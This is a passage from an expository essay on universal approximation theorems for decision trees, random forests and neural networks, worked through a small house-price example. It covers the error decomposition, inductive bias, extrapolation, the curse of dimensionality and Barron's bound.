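# Random forests and deep networks as universal approximators, and what approximation does and does not explain

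## What trees, forests and networks are, and what is claimed for them

Random forests and deep neural networks are two families of models that learn from examples to make predictions. Analysts often use forests for data in tables, while networks underlie today's image recognisers and language models. Both families build one complicated function out of many simple units. The unit is a yes/no test on one input variable in a forest, and a weighted sum of inputs passed through a fixed nonlinear function in a network. Mathematicians have proved that both families contain a close match for almost any function, if the models are allowed to be large enough. This result, called universal approximation, supports much narrower claims than people make for it. Textbooks give it as a reason why machine learning works, and people who argue about AI sometimes take it to mean that a network could learn anything.

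A small invented example is enough to build all of these models. Six houses have sold, and the task is to predict the price of a seventh from its size and age. The target function is the true relation between size, age and price. It is unknown, and the six sales are the only data available.

| House | Size (m²) | Age (years) | Price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 150 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 210 |
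| C | 80 | 50 | 170 |
| D | 130 | 5 | 390 |
| E | 120 | 60 | 290 |
| F | 150 | 45 | 310 |

### Trees and forests

A regression tree sends each house through a sequence of tests of the form "is this variable at least so much?" until it arrives at an end point, or leaf. The prediction, in the definition that Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016), in *Neural Random Forests*, use, is the average price of the training houses in that leaf:

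$$t(x) = \frac{1}{N(A)} \sum_{i:\, x_i \in A} y_i$$

Here $A$ is the leaf that contains house $x$, $N(A)$ is the number of training houses in it, and the $y_i$ are their prices.

For the six sales, a sensible first test is whether the house has at least 100 square metres, and a sensible second test, on both branches, is whether it is at least 25 years old. That gives four leaves: 160 for small old houses (the average of A and C), 210 for small new ones, 300 for large old ones and 390 for large new ones. A seventh house of 110 square metres and 15 years is large and new, so the tree predicts 390. The standard training method, greedy splitting, grows this tree. At each step it chooses the test that most improves the fit immediately, and it never revises an earlier one.

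That leaf holds only house D, and one example is a weak basis for a prediction. A random forest reduces this dependence on single examples by averaging many different trees. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method, and *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) randomizes the trees in two ways. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and about a third are left out. At each test, the procedure can choose only from a small random subset of the input variables. The trees grow to full size and are not trimmed. The forest predicts a number by averaging the trees' predictions and a category by taking their vote.

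Suppose one tree's random sample leaves out house D. If that tree again splits first on size at 100 square metres, it can only group the seventh house with E or F, so it predicts 290 or 310. If three trees predict 390, 290 and 310, the forest predicts their average, 330.

Breiman also worked out when averaging pays. If each tree is right on average, then

$$\text{error of forest} \;\le\; \bar\rho \times \text{average error of a tree},$$

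where $\bar\rho$ is a weighted correlation between the errors of two randomly chosen trees. On a well-known set of Boston housing data, he estimated a mean squared error of 26.3 for the single trees and a correlation of 0.45. The product is 11.8, and his matching estimate for the forest was 11.6. (His tests in these runs used random mixtures of two inputs, a variant of the method.) Averaging cancels the mistakes that trees make separately. A mistake that they all share survives it.

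### Networks

Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes neural networks as "big functions built by composing many small ones". Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. In the notation of Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, a whole layer of units computes

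$$f^{(l)}(x) = \sigma\left(W^{(l)}x + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where the matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights and $b^{(l)}$ the constants, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\max\{0, z\}$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such bend the layers would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Layers between input and output go by the name of hidden layers, and a deep network has several.

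Two units are enough for the houses:

$$\text{price} = 130 + 2\max\{0,\ \text{size}-50\} + 1\max\{0,\ \text{size}-4\times\text{age}\}$$

The first unit responds to floor space beyond 50 square metres. The second is above zero only for houses that are new in proportion to their size, which are B and D among the six. This small network's predictions are within 20 (thousand) of every price in the table. It predicts 300 for the seventh house.

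Training means finding the weights. One chooses a measure of error, called the loss (say, the average squared gap between predicted and actual price), starts from arbitrary weights, and then changes them by small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

with $C$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Take the house network, set the weight on its second unit to 0 and hold everything else fixed. The predictions for B and D now fall short by 40 and 100, so the loss goes down as the weight goes up. With a step size of 0.0001, the first step takes the weight from 0 to about 0.41 and the second to about 0.64, and it settles near 0.94. Real training moves all the weights together, up to billions of them, and usually computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples, a variant that goes by the name of stochastic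 gradient descent. With a single weight, as here, the loss has one lowest point and the steps lead to it. No such assurance holds in general.

Biau and colleagues show how to rewrite any regression tree exactly as a network with two hidden layers. Each test becomes a unit in the first layer that outputs +1 or −1, depending on which side of the split the house falls. Each leaf becomes a unit in the second layer, connected only to the tests on its own path, with a threshold that lets it output +1 only when all those tests come out the right way. The last layer then outputs the average for the leaf the house reaches. The house tree, with three tests and four leaves, becomes a network with three units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. So trees and networks may differ less in which functions they can represent than in how training picks one.

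### Three readings of one claim

A textbook chapter, *Universal approximation*, makes the claim for trees and networks together: combine enough simple units, tune their parameters correctly, and the result comes as close as one likes to any function that is continuous apart from some jumps. The precise version concerns a family of models $\mathcal F$ and a bounded, closed region $K$ of possible inputs. The family is a universal approximator if, for every continuous function $g$ on $K$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, it contains some $f$ with

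$$\sup_{x \in K} |f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon,$$

that is, within tolerance even at the worst point. George Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved this for networks with one hidden layer in 1989. For trees the intuition is easy, because a staircase with narrow enough steps follows any smooth slope.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, separates three statements that people often confuse: that a good model exists somewhere in the family, that a good model of practical size exists, and that a training algorithm will find one from data. The 1989 theorems establish the first but not the second. If house prices depended on ten variables and each were cut into ten bands, a table with a price for every combination would count as a good approximator, but it would need ten billion entries. Even a network of modest size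 with the right weights is of no use if gradient descent doesn't reach those weights from its arbitrary starting point.

There is little dispute about this among people who have looked closely. Berzal says depth is formally necessary to represent some functions efficiently, but still writes that the approximation theorems guarantee nothing about efficiency, training or performance on new data. The sceptical *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concedes that representational capacity, the range of functions a family can express, is not the bottleneck. It objects that nobody has shown that training can find the right function for a complex system, or even that anyone can specify that function.

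### Where the error comes from

Statisticians have a formula that keeps these matters apart. Write $E(f)$ for the expected error of a predictor $f$ on new cases. Let $f^*$ be the best predictor there could be, $f^*_{\mathcal F}$ the best one in the chosen family, $f_n$ the member of the family that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the one that training actually returns. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error, averaged over random draws of the examples, into

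$$\underbrace{E(f^*_{\mathcal F}) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

Approximation error is the error that would remain with unlimited data and perfect training. Real prices do not come in four flat steps, so no four-leaf tree can match them. Estimation error comes from having only six sales. House D may have sold for a high price because its buyer was unusually keen, and the tree would then predict too high a price for every large new house. Optimisation error arises when the training procedure misses the best fit to the examples. Greedy splitting can miss it by choosing the best first test when a worse one would have allowed an excellent second test.

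A larger family has a smaller approximation error but usually a larger estimation error, which more examples reduce. Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term to find out how carefully one should train when computing time, rather than data, is scarce. In their analysis of a simple class of models whose loss has a single minimum, the stochastic methods were the worst at minimising the loss but reached the lowest error on new cases in a given time, because each step takes little computation, which leaves time for more examples.

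Universal approximation concerns only the approximation error. It implies that this error can be made as small as one likes by choosing a large enough family, but the rest of the error can still take any value.

### Inductive bias

Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that exactly one member of the family fits the examples best. That assumption fails in large models, where a great many parameter settings fit every example perfectly but give different predictions on other inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a learning algorithm must then choose among them. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the examples equally well.

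In the house example, the tree and the network both come within 20 of all six prices, yet they differ by 90 on the seventh house. For a house of 300 square metres and 60 years, far outside the table, the tree predicts 300 and the network 690. The tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last test while the network's keeps rising, and the six sales give no reason to prefer either.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the problem by counting functions. Take functions with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, and suppose that inputs 4, 8 and 11 have given outputs 4, 8 and 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that agree with these observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible outputs for input 0. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but the reason to prefer that guess has to come from outside the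 data.

An inductive bias can be a restriction, such as allowing only trees with four leaves, or only a preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for preferences. He fitted curves with a polynomial of order 15, which is flexible enough to fit almost any data, and added a penalty that grew with the power of each term. It did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15, at every sample size and on each of the three problems he tried. A very large family of functions can therefore still generalise well if the preference suits the problem.

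### Shared categories and shared values

A preference can suit the problem and still produce a model that people would find strange. For example, the second unit in the house network computes size minus four times age, which helps to predict prices but is not how estate agents sort houses. Human-aligned structure means internal categories, rules or preferences that match those people use or endorse, including on inputs unlike the training examples.

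This covers two things, the first of which is sharing people's categories. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" based on the snow behind the wolves. It also describes a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour equal amounts into both. A child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still quarrel over it, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

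The other is sharing people's values, a goal that *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) calls "notoriously difficult to define and measure". Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that what people value depends on the concepts they use, so a system with the wrong concepts will misread their values. In the experiments in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), agents with more human-like representations learned human value functions faster and more safely. This suggests that shared categories help, but not that they are enough, since someone can understand another person's concepts and still swindle them.

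Theorems can establish whether a good approximation exists and how many units it needs, and some also cover what greedy splitting or gradient descent will reach. Training experiments are the main way to learn which of many equally good fits a method tends to produce in practice. A benchmark score measures total error, usually on data much like the training data. If every wolf in the test pictures stands in snow, the score cannot distinguish a network that detects wolves from one that detects snow. Researchers can distinguish them by examining the inside of the trained network, or by comparing its response to a picture of a wolf on a beach with people's responses.

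## Existence theorems on what enough simple units can approximate

The proof that a close match exists is short when there is only one input. Suppose a house's price depends only on its size, sizes run from 50 to 150 square metres, and one more square metre never changes the price by more than 4 thousand. To predict the price to within 20 thousand at every size, we can divide the range into 20 pieces of 5 square metres and use the true price at the left end of each piece as the prediction for the whole piece. Every house is within 5 square metres of the left end of its piece, so no prediction is off by more than 5 × 4 = 20 thousand.

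In general, let $g$ be the target function on the interval from 0 to 1, and let $M$ be the most it can change per unit of $x$. With $N$ equal pieces, and $b$ the left end of the piece that contains $x$,

$$|g(x)-g(b)| \;\le\; M\,|x-b| \;\le\; \frac{M}{N},$$

which is at most $\varepsilon$ as soon as $N \ge M/\varepsilon$. Some continuous functions have no such $M$, because they become arbitrarily steep (the square root does so near zero). But on a closed, bounded interval a continuous function always varies by less than $\varepsilon$ within each piece, provided the pieces are narrow enough. The proof needs a closed and bounded region for this step. On the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 itself left out, the function $1/x$ rises without limit, and no finite number of constant pieces can follow it.

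### Steps, bumps and grids

A tree can represent this staircase directly. Each boundary between pieces is one test, so the 20 pieces take 19 tests and 20 leaves. If the tests are in a sensible order, each house goes through at most five. A forest of identical copies of the tree gives the same predictions, so forests can approximate anything that trees can.

For a network, take units that output 1 when $x \ge b_i$ and 0 otherwise, where $b_0, b_1, \dots$ are the left ends of the pieces. *Universal approximation* sets

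$$f(x)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} a_i\,\mathbf 1(x\ge b_i),\qquad a_0=g(b_0),\quad a_i=g(b_i)-g(b_{i-1}).$$

On the piece that starts at $b_k$, the units up to number $k$ are on, and their weights add up to $g(b_k)$ because the intermediate values of $g$ cancel. The network needs fewer units where $g$ is nearly flat, since it needs a new step only when $g$ has changed by $\varepsilon$.

Most networks use units that rise smoothly instead of jumping, such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1. With $z = 1000x - 200$, it is below 0.01 at $x = 0.195$ and above 0.99 at $x = 0.205$, so it is nearly a step at 0.2. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, combines pairs of these units into bumps: one unit steps up by $h$ at the start of a piece and the other steps down by $h$ at its end. Near a boundary between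 pieces, the output moves gradually from one constant to the next. Both constants are close to the target there, so the gradual change does not spoil the approximation. Rectified linear units also work in pairs, since $\max\{0,z\}-\max\{0,z-1\}$ is 0 up to $z = 0$, rises to 1 at $z = 1$ and stays there. Berzal uses this pair to apply a 1989 theorem by Ken-ichi Funahashi, which covers only bounded units, to rectified linear units.

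With two inputs, say size and age, the pieces become the cells of a grid, small enough that the price varies by less than $\varepsilon$ within each. A tree needs one leaf per cell, and the error bound is the same as before. A network needs a second hidden layer. For each cell, one pair of steps makes a bump of height 1 over the cell's size band, and another pair does the same over its age band. Their sum is 2 inside the cell, 1 in the rest of the two bands and 0 elsewhere, so a unit in the second layer that switches on above 1.5 is on only inside the cell. With $d$ inputs the threshold is $d-\tfrac12$, and the number of cells grows exponentially with $d$.

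With smooth units, this construction fails at the corners where four cells meet. Each bump is only half on there, so the sum for each of the four cells is 1, which is too low to turn on any of the four towers. Neural Networks and Deep Learning fixes this by averaging many such networks, each on a slightly shifted grid. If the bad spots are small enough, any input lies in a bad spot of at most one network, so averaging 100 of them reduces the resulting error to a hundredth. Without a fix like this, the grid argument bounds the average error over the region but not the worst error.

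### Every tree is a network

The exact translation of trees into networks by Biau and colleagues, described earlier, has the same two layers, one for the tests and one for the leaves. Write $\tau(u)$ for a unit that outputs +1 when $u \ge 0$ and −1 otherwise. For the house tree, the first layer is

$$u_1=\tau(\text{size}-100),\qquad u_2=\tau(\text{age}-25),\qquad u_3=\tau(\text{age}-25).$$

The units $u_2$ and $u_3$ are identical here only because both branches happen to use the same age. Each leaf's unit in the second layer adds up the tests on its own path. A test counts with weight +1 if the path takes the "yes" branch and −1 if it takes "no", and the constant is $-\ell+\tfrac12$, where $\ell$ is the number of tests on the path. For the leaf of large new houses this gives

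$$v=\tau\left(u_1-u_3-2+\tfrac12\right).$$

The seventh house, with 110 square metres and 15 years, has $u_1=+1$ and $u_2=u_3=-1$. The sum inside the brackets is 0.5, and $v=+1$. If even one test on the path had come out the wrong way, the sum would have been −1.5 or lower. The other three leaf units output −1. The output layer gives each leaf unit half the average price of its leaf as its weight, and half the total of all the averages as its constant:

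$$\tfrac12(390-300-210-160)+\tfrac12(390+300+210+160)=390.$$

The same construction turns any tree with $K$ leaves into a network with $K-1$ split units and $K$ leaf units. A forest becomes a set of these networks, one per tree, whose outputs are averaged.

The reverse translation is only approximate. Each split unit uses a single input, whereas the house network from the introduction has a unit that mixes size and age. A tree can follow that unit's slope only in small rectangular steps. The translated network is unsuitable for gradient descent as it stands, because a unit that jumps has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, which gives the method no direction to move in. Biau and colleagues therefore replace $\tau(u)$ with a smooth curve, $\tanh(\gamma u)$, which approaches the jump as $\gamma$ grows, and continue training from the tree's weights.

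### One hidden layer is enough

The grid construction uses two hidden layers, but one will do, even with many inputs. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved this by quite different routes. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then found exactly which nonlinearities work. All three papers concern functions of the form

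$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+\theta_j),$$

where $w_j\cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. With enough units and suitable weights $\alpha_j$, $w_j$ and offsets $\theta_j$, $G$ comes as close as one likes to the target. There is no limit on $N$ or on the size of the weights. The conditions differ.

| Theorem | Nonlinearity $\sigma$ | Targets | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
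| Cybenko | Continuous, tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right | Continuous functions on the unit cube | Worst error on the cube |
| Hornik and colleagues | Never decreases, tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, may jump | Continuous functions on any closed, bounded region | Worst error on the region |
| Hornik and colleagues | As above | Any measurable function (in practice, any function at all), with inputs from a fixed probability distribution | Probability of a noticeable error |
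| Leshno and colleagues | Not a polynomial; bounded on bounded intervals, with jumps only on a negligible set | Continuous functions on any closed, bounded region | Worst error on the region |

Cybenko argues by contradiction. If the networks could not come close to some continuous function, standard results of functional analysis would give a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube, not zero everywhere, under which the output of every possible unit averages to zero. A unit with very large weights approximates a step along a flat cut through the cube, so the net mass on either side of every flat cut would also have to be zero. A calculation with Fourier transforms shows that only the zero distribution has this property. The proof is short, but unlike the staircase construction, it does not give the weights or the number of units. Cybenko wrote that most problems would probably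 need "astronomical numbers of terms".

Hornik and colleagues start from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It concerns a collection of continuous functions on a closed, bounded region that contains the sums, multiples and products of its members, has a member that distinguishes any two points, and has at each point a member that is not zero there. Such a collection comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function. Sums of sigmoid units fail the condition on products, because the product of two sigmoids is not a sum of sigmoids. Cosines pass it:

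$$\cos a\,\cos b=\tfrac12\cos(a+b)+\tfrac12\cos(a-b).$$

So sums of cosines, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, can approximate any continuous function. Each cosine is a function of a single number, so a staircase of units can approximate it, as in the one-variable proof.

The same paper also proves that if $\sigma$ actually reaches 0 and 1, a network with $n$ hidden units can match any $n$ examples exactly. A network with six hidden units could therefore reproduce the six house prices, and with different weights it could reproduce six random prices. A perfect fit to the examples is therefore not evidence that a network has found a relation between size, age and price.

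Leshno and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition, which polynomial activation functions do not meet. For example, if every unit squares its weighted sum, the network computes a quadratic function, however many units it has. Every quadratic differs from $x^3$ by at least 0.25 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1.

To see why everything else works, take a smooth $\sigma$ and three units whose input weights are $h$, 0 and $-h$. As $h$ shrinks,

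$$\frac{\sigma(\theta+hx)-2\sigma(\theta)+\sigma(\theta-hx)}{h^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma''(\theta)\,x^2.$$

If the second derivative $\sigma''$ is nonzero at some $\theta$, three units can approximate $x^2$ as closely as one likes. More units approximate higher powers in the same way, because for every order, a smooth function that is not a polynomial has a point where its derivative of that order is nonzero. Weierstrass's theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval then completes the one-variable proof. The output weights, $1/h^2$, grow without limit as the accuracy improves, so the proof depends on allowing arbitrarily large weights. If $\sigma$ has kinks or jumps, the proof first smooths it by averaging shifted copies.

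The offsets $\theta_j$ also matter, because without them a network of sine units outputs 0 at $x=0$ and so cannot closely approximate the cosine, which is 1 there.

### Almost any nonlinearity will do

Current networks have many layers and nonlinearities that combine several inputs at once, such as attention, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, prove a theorem that covers most such networks. Under two conditions, a family of feedforward (loop-free) networks is a universal approximator on the unit cube if and only if at least one of its nonlinearities is not affine, meaning that it is not just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

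The two conditions are that the nonlinearities can operate side by side in a layer and that they are "definable", a notion from mathematical logic that rules out endlessly complicated shapes. For example, a definable function of one variable can equal zero only on a finite number of points and intervals. The sine on the whole line is not definable, because it crosses zero infinitely often. The rectified linear unit, the sigmoid and attention are all definable.

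Half of the theorem is the familiar point that layers achieve nothing without some bend between them. The other half may seem to conflict with the result of Leshno and colleagues, because squaring is not affine and yet fails with one hidden layer. Extra layers remove the conflict. Squares give products, through

$$xy=\tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\right],$$

and products of products give every polynomial, so a deep enough network of squaring units can approximate anything continuous.

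The theorem assumes continuous nonlinearities, which excludes the yes/no tests of a tree, though the grid argument already deals with trees. It also does not cover convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same weights at every position, because that restriction removes many of the functions that an unrestricted network could compute. For the architectures it does cover, Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator". Knowing that two such architectures are universal therefore does not help a designer choose between them. Kratsios and colleagues recommend comparing architectures by their inductive bias, symmetry, stability and behaviour in training, among other things.

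### Sums of one-split trees

Some families of models are not universal at any size. Boosting is a method that adds up small trees, fitting each new one to the errors that remain. Its smallest trees have a single test and go by the name of stumps. A stump depends on one variable, so a sum of stumps, however long, has the form $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ when there are two inputs. Every function of this form satisfies

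$$f(0,0)+f(1,1)-f(0,1)-f(1,0)=0.$$

For the product $x_1x_2$ the same combination equals 1. The absolute errors at the four corners must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The function $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac14$ is off by exactly 0.25 at each corner and by less everywhere else, so no sum of one-variable functions has a smaller maximum error. Adding more stumps cannot bring that error below 0.25. Products are common in practice. For example, the value of a building is its floor area times the price per square metre.

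A second test solves the problem. A tree that tests whether $x_1\ge a$ and then whether $x_2\ge b$ can single out the block of inputs where both hold. Adding and subtracting four such blocks can produce any rectangle, so the grid proof applies again. *Boosting with early stopping* shows that sums of functions constant on rectangles can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and *Infinitesimal gradient boosting* (2021) proves a counterpart for the average squared error. With more inputs, the trees need more tests. A tree with $K$ leaves has $K-1$ tests and can combine at most $K-1$ variables, so a sum of such trees cannot reproduce a product of $K$ variables. Breiman's forests avoid this limit because their trees grow to full size.

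Boosting larger trees can work better than boosting stumps even when the target is a sum of one-variable functions. *Comment* (2008), a reply to a review of boosting, reports a simulation in which the true boundary between two classes had that form. Boosted stumps still made more errors on new cases than boosted larger trees, even when training stopped at the best moment. So a family that contains the right function and little else can still produce less accurate predictions than a broader one.

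### Outside the region

The theorems guarantee closeness only on a bounded region (or, for measurable functions, where inputs are likely to fall). Suppose a network approximates a target well for $x$ between −1 and 1, and we add one more unit, $c\max\{0,x-1\}$. The output stays the same inside the region, because the new unit is zero there, but beyond $x=1$ the unit adds $c(x-1)$ to the output. Both networks satisfy the theorem equally well for any $c$, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either one's predictions beyond $x=1$.

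Outside the interval where a model approximates its target, its predictions depend on its units. Suppose the target is $x^2$, and both a tree and a network of rectified linear units are within 0.01 of it between −1 and 1. At $x=10$ the true value is 100. The tree, with no test beyond 1, predicts about 1. A network that joins points on the curve with ten straight pieces, each 0.2 wide, extends its last piece, which has slope 1.8, and predicts 17.2.

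*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) notes that trees cannot forecast values beyond the range of the training data, which is a problem when forecasting quantities that grow from year to year. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) shows that a random forest fails to continue even a straight-line trend, and gives the search for new materials as a case where predictions in sparsely sampled regions matter.

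A network of rectified linear units computes a function with finitely many straight pieces, so along any direction it eventually becomes a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that this happens in trained networks almost as soon as inputs leave the range of the data, and proved that the predictions of networks with one hidden layer quickly approach a line. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the count of pieces concerns what the architecture can represent, while the proof concerns where gradient descent leads. In this case, both imply a straight line far from the data. The same paper cites an earlier finding that such networks can classify inputs far from any training example with arbitrarily high confidence, because the score keeps growing along the line. A network of sigmoids instead levels off far from the data, as a tree does.

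### Polynomials and lookup tables are universal too

Many kinds of model are universal approximators. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are universal. So are sums of sines and cosines, and kernel methods that add up bell-shaped curves centred on chosen points. *Universal approximation* proves universality in a few lines for sums of exponentials, which satisfy the Stone–Weierstrass condition on products because $e^a e^b=e^{a+b}$. A lookup table that stores the target's value at the points of a fine grid and interpolates between them is universal by the same argument as the tree.

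Universal approximation cannot explain why neural networks succeed where other methods fail, because polynomials have the same property and nobody recognises faces with high-degree polynomials in the raw pixels. This weakens the inference Hornik and colleagues drew from their theorems in 1989, that the successes of neural networks are "not just flukes" but reflect universal approximation. Universality may not be necessary either, since convolutional networks became the standard tool for images while giving up some generality.

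Their argument about failure is stronger. They reason that if a network does badly, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units or a target that the inputs don't determine. This does rule out the possibility that no network of this kind could do the job. But a network can also fail because someone uses it outside the region where it closely approximated the target.

The proofs also don't show whether a model has structure that people would recognise. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes its own construction as essentially a lookup table for the target function. Someone enters the right output values cell by cell, so the construction works equally well for a law of physics or for random numbers smoothed into a continuous curve. *Universal approximation* gives the extreme example of a function that maps any text of up to 128,000 bytes to the next bit of a very smart person's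 reply. Some network approximates this function closely, and so does some enormous decision tree. Either could have an entry for every possible text without containing any of the concepts that the person used to reach the answers.

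## Size theorems on how many units a function needs

The grid construction proves that a good tree or network exists and also gives its size. Suppose the target has $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. For a tolerance of 0.05, it is enough to divide each input's range into 10 equal bands and, throughout each cell, predict the target's value at the centre, since no point in a cell is more than 0.05 from the centre in any coordinate.

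Dividing each of $d$ inputs into 10 intervals gives $10^d$ cells, so two inputs need 100. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, a common format for handwritten digits, has 784 inputs and needs $10^{784}$ cells, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality.

### Why a cleverer method does not help

Some targets contain as much information as the grid. Examples are the functions with a small pyramid in every cell, each 0.05 high at the centre, falling to zero at the edges, and pointing up or down independently of the rest. Each of these functions changes no faster than its inputs. Any two of them are 0.1 apart at the centre of at least one cell, so no prediction there can be closer than 0.05 to both. A model that can get closer than 0.05 to every one of them, whether it is a tree, a network or anything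 else, therefore needs a separate setting for each of the $2^{10^d}$ functions, so its parameters must hold at least $10^d$ bits.

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved a bound in 1989 that counts parameters instead of bits. As Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, state it, if the targets have $r$ bounded derivatives, a method that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on all of them needs at least

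$$n \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

parameters, where $c$ depends only on $d$ and $r$. Smoothness helps, since it divides the exponent by $r$, but a target with 784 inputs would need 392 derivatives to be as cheap as a two-input target with one.

The theorem assumes that the parameters depend continuously on the target, so a tiny change in the target never makes them jump. To see why this matters, let the pyramids' heights range from −0.05 to 0.05, with at least one pyramid at full height, up or down. If there are fewer parameters than pyramids, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that some target $g$ gets the same parameters as its mirror image $-g$. The model then makes the same predictions for both targets, but they differ by 0.1 at the centre of a full-height pyramid, so the model is off by at least 0.05 on one of them. To guarantee a smaller error, a continuous method needs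 at least $10^d$ parameters, as many as the grid has cells.

### Packing many numbers into one weight

Continuity is a natural requirement for a method, because without it a small error in measuring the target can change the whole model. However, *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) notes that it need not hold in applications, particularly for neural networks. In *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2018) calculated how much a network gains without it. With $W$ weights, the error for targets like those above can shrink like $W^{-2/d}$ instead of $W^{-1/d}$, but no faster. The number of weights needed for a given accuracy therefore falls to roughly its square root.

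Part of the network interpolates the target on a coarse grid. The rest corrects the remaining error on a much finer grid, with each correction rounded to a multiple of a small amount. Neighbouring corrections then differ by −1, 0 or +1 times that amount, so one base-3 digit can record each difference, and a single weight can hold all the digits for one patch of the coarse grid. For example, the digits 2, 1, 0, 2 stand for the differences +1, 0, −1, +1. Further layers read the digits one at a time by multiplying the weight by 3, taking the whole-number part as the next digit, and repeating with the remainder. The network therefore has to be very deep, with a number of layers roughly proportional to $W$ for the full gain. The rounding also makes the weights depend discontinuously on the target, since a slight change in the target can change a digit.

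For the 784-pixel picture, packing reduces the number of weights from about $10^{784}$ to about $10^{392}$, ignoring constant factors. Each packed weight would then need about $10^{392}$ digits, so the total amount of information stays the same. Ordinary 32-bit weights cannot hold that many digits, so the network would need more than $10^{782}$ of them just to store the required bits.

All of these lower bounds concern the worst target in a class. Mhaskar and colleagues note that such a target might be "unreasonably pathological", and the pyramids fit that description because their $10^{784}$ heights are unrelated to one another. It is more useful to ask which targets can be approximated with fewer units than these bounds require.

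### Targets made of slow waves

Andrew Barron found a large class in 1993. A Fourier transform writes a function $f$ as a sum of waves, where $\hat f(\omega)$ is the amplitude of the wave that runs in the direction of $\omega$ with $\|\omega\|$ cycles per unit of distance. In the form that Zhao gives, the condition is that

$$C_f = 2\pi\int \|\omega\|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

is finite. On a bounded region, for every $k$, some network with one hidden layer of $k$ units then satisfies

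$$\int |f(x)-f_k(x)|^2\,d\mu(x)\;\le\;\frac{c\,C_f^2}{k},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the inputs and $c$ depends on the size of the region and on conventions. Four times as many units halve the typical error, whether there are two inputs or 784.

The proof treats the target as an average. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a staircase of step units along that direction can reproduce it, and the total height of the steps is at most proportional to the wave's amplitude times its frequency. Adding up all the waves gives a mixture of steps whose total height is at most proportional to $C_f$. Averaging $k$ steps drawn at random from this mixture gives an expected squared error that depends on $k$ and on how much the steps vary, but not on how many steps the mixture contains. At least one draw has a squared error no larger than the expected value, so a network of $k$ units with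 that accuracy exists.

The catch is that $C_f$ can itself grow with the number of inputs. Zhao works out a mild case, the bell-shaped function $e^{-\pi\|x\|^2}$, for which $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt{2\pi d}$. Going from 2 inputs to 784 multiplies the guaranteed number of units by 392, which is affordable. For a bad case, take

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d}\frac{3}{2\sqrt2}\left(\sin 2\pi x_j+\tfrac13\sin 6\pi x_j\right).$$

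Each factor stays between −1 and 1, but the amplitudes of its two waves add up to $\sqrt2$. Multiplying out the product gives waves whose amplitudes add up to $2^{d/2}$, so $C_f$ is even larger. With 784 inputs, $C_f$ exceeds $10^{118}$, which makes the bound useless.

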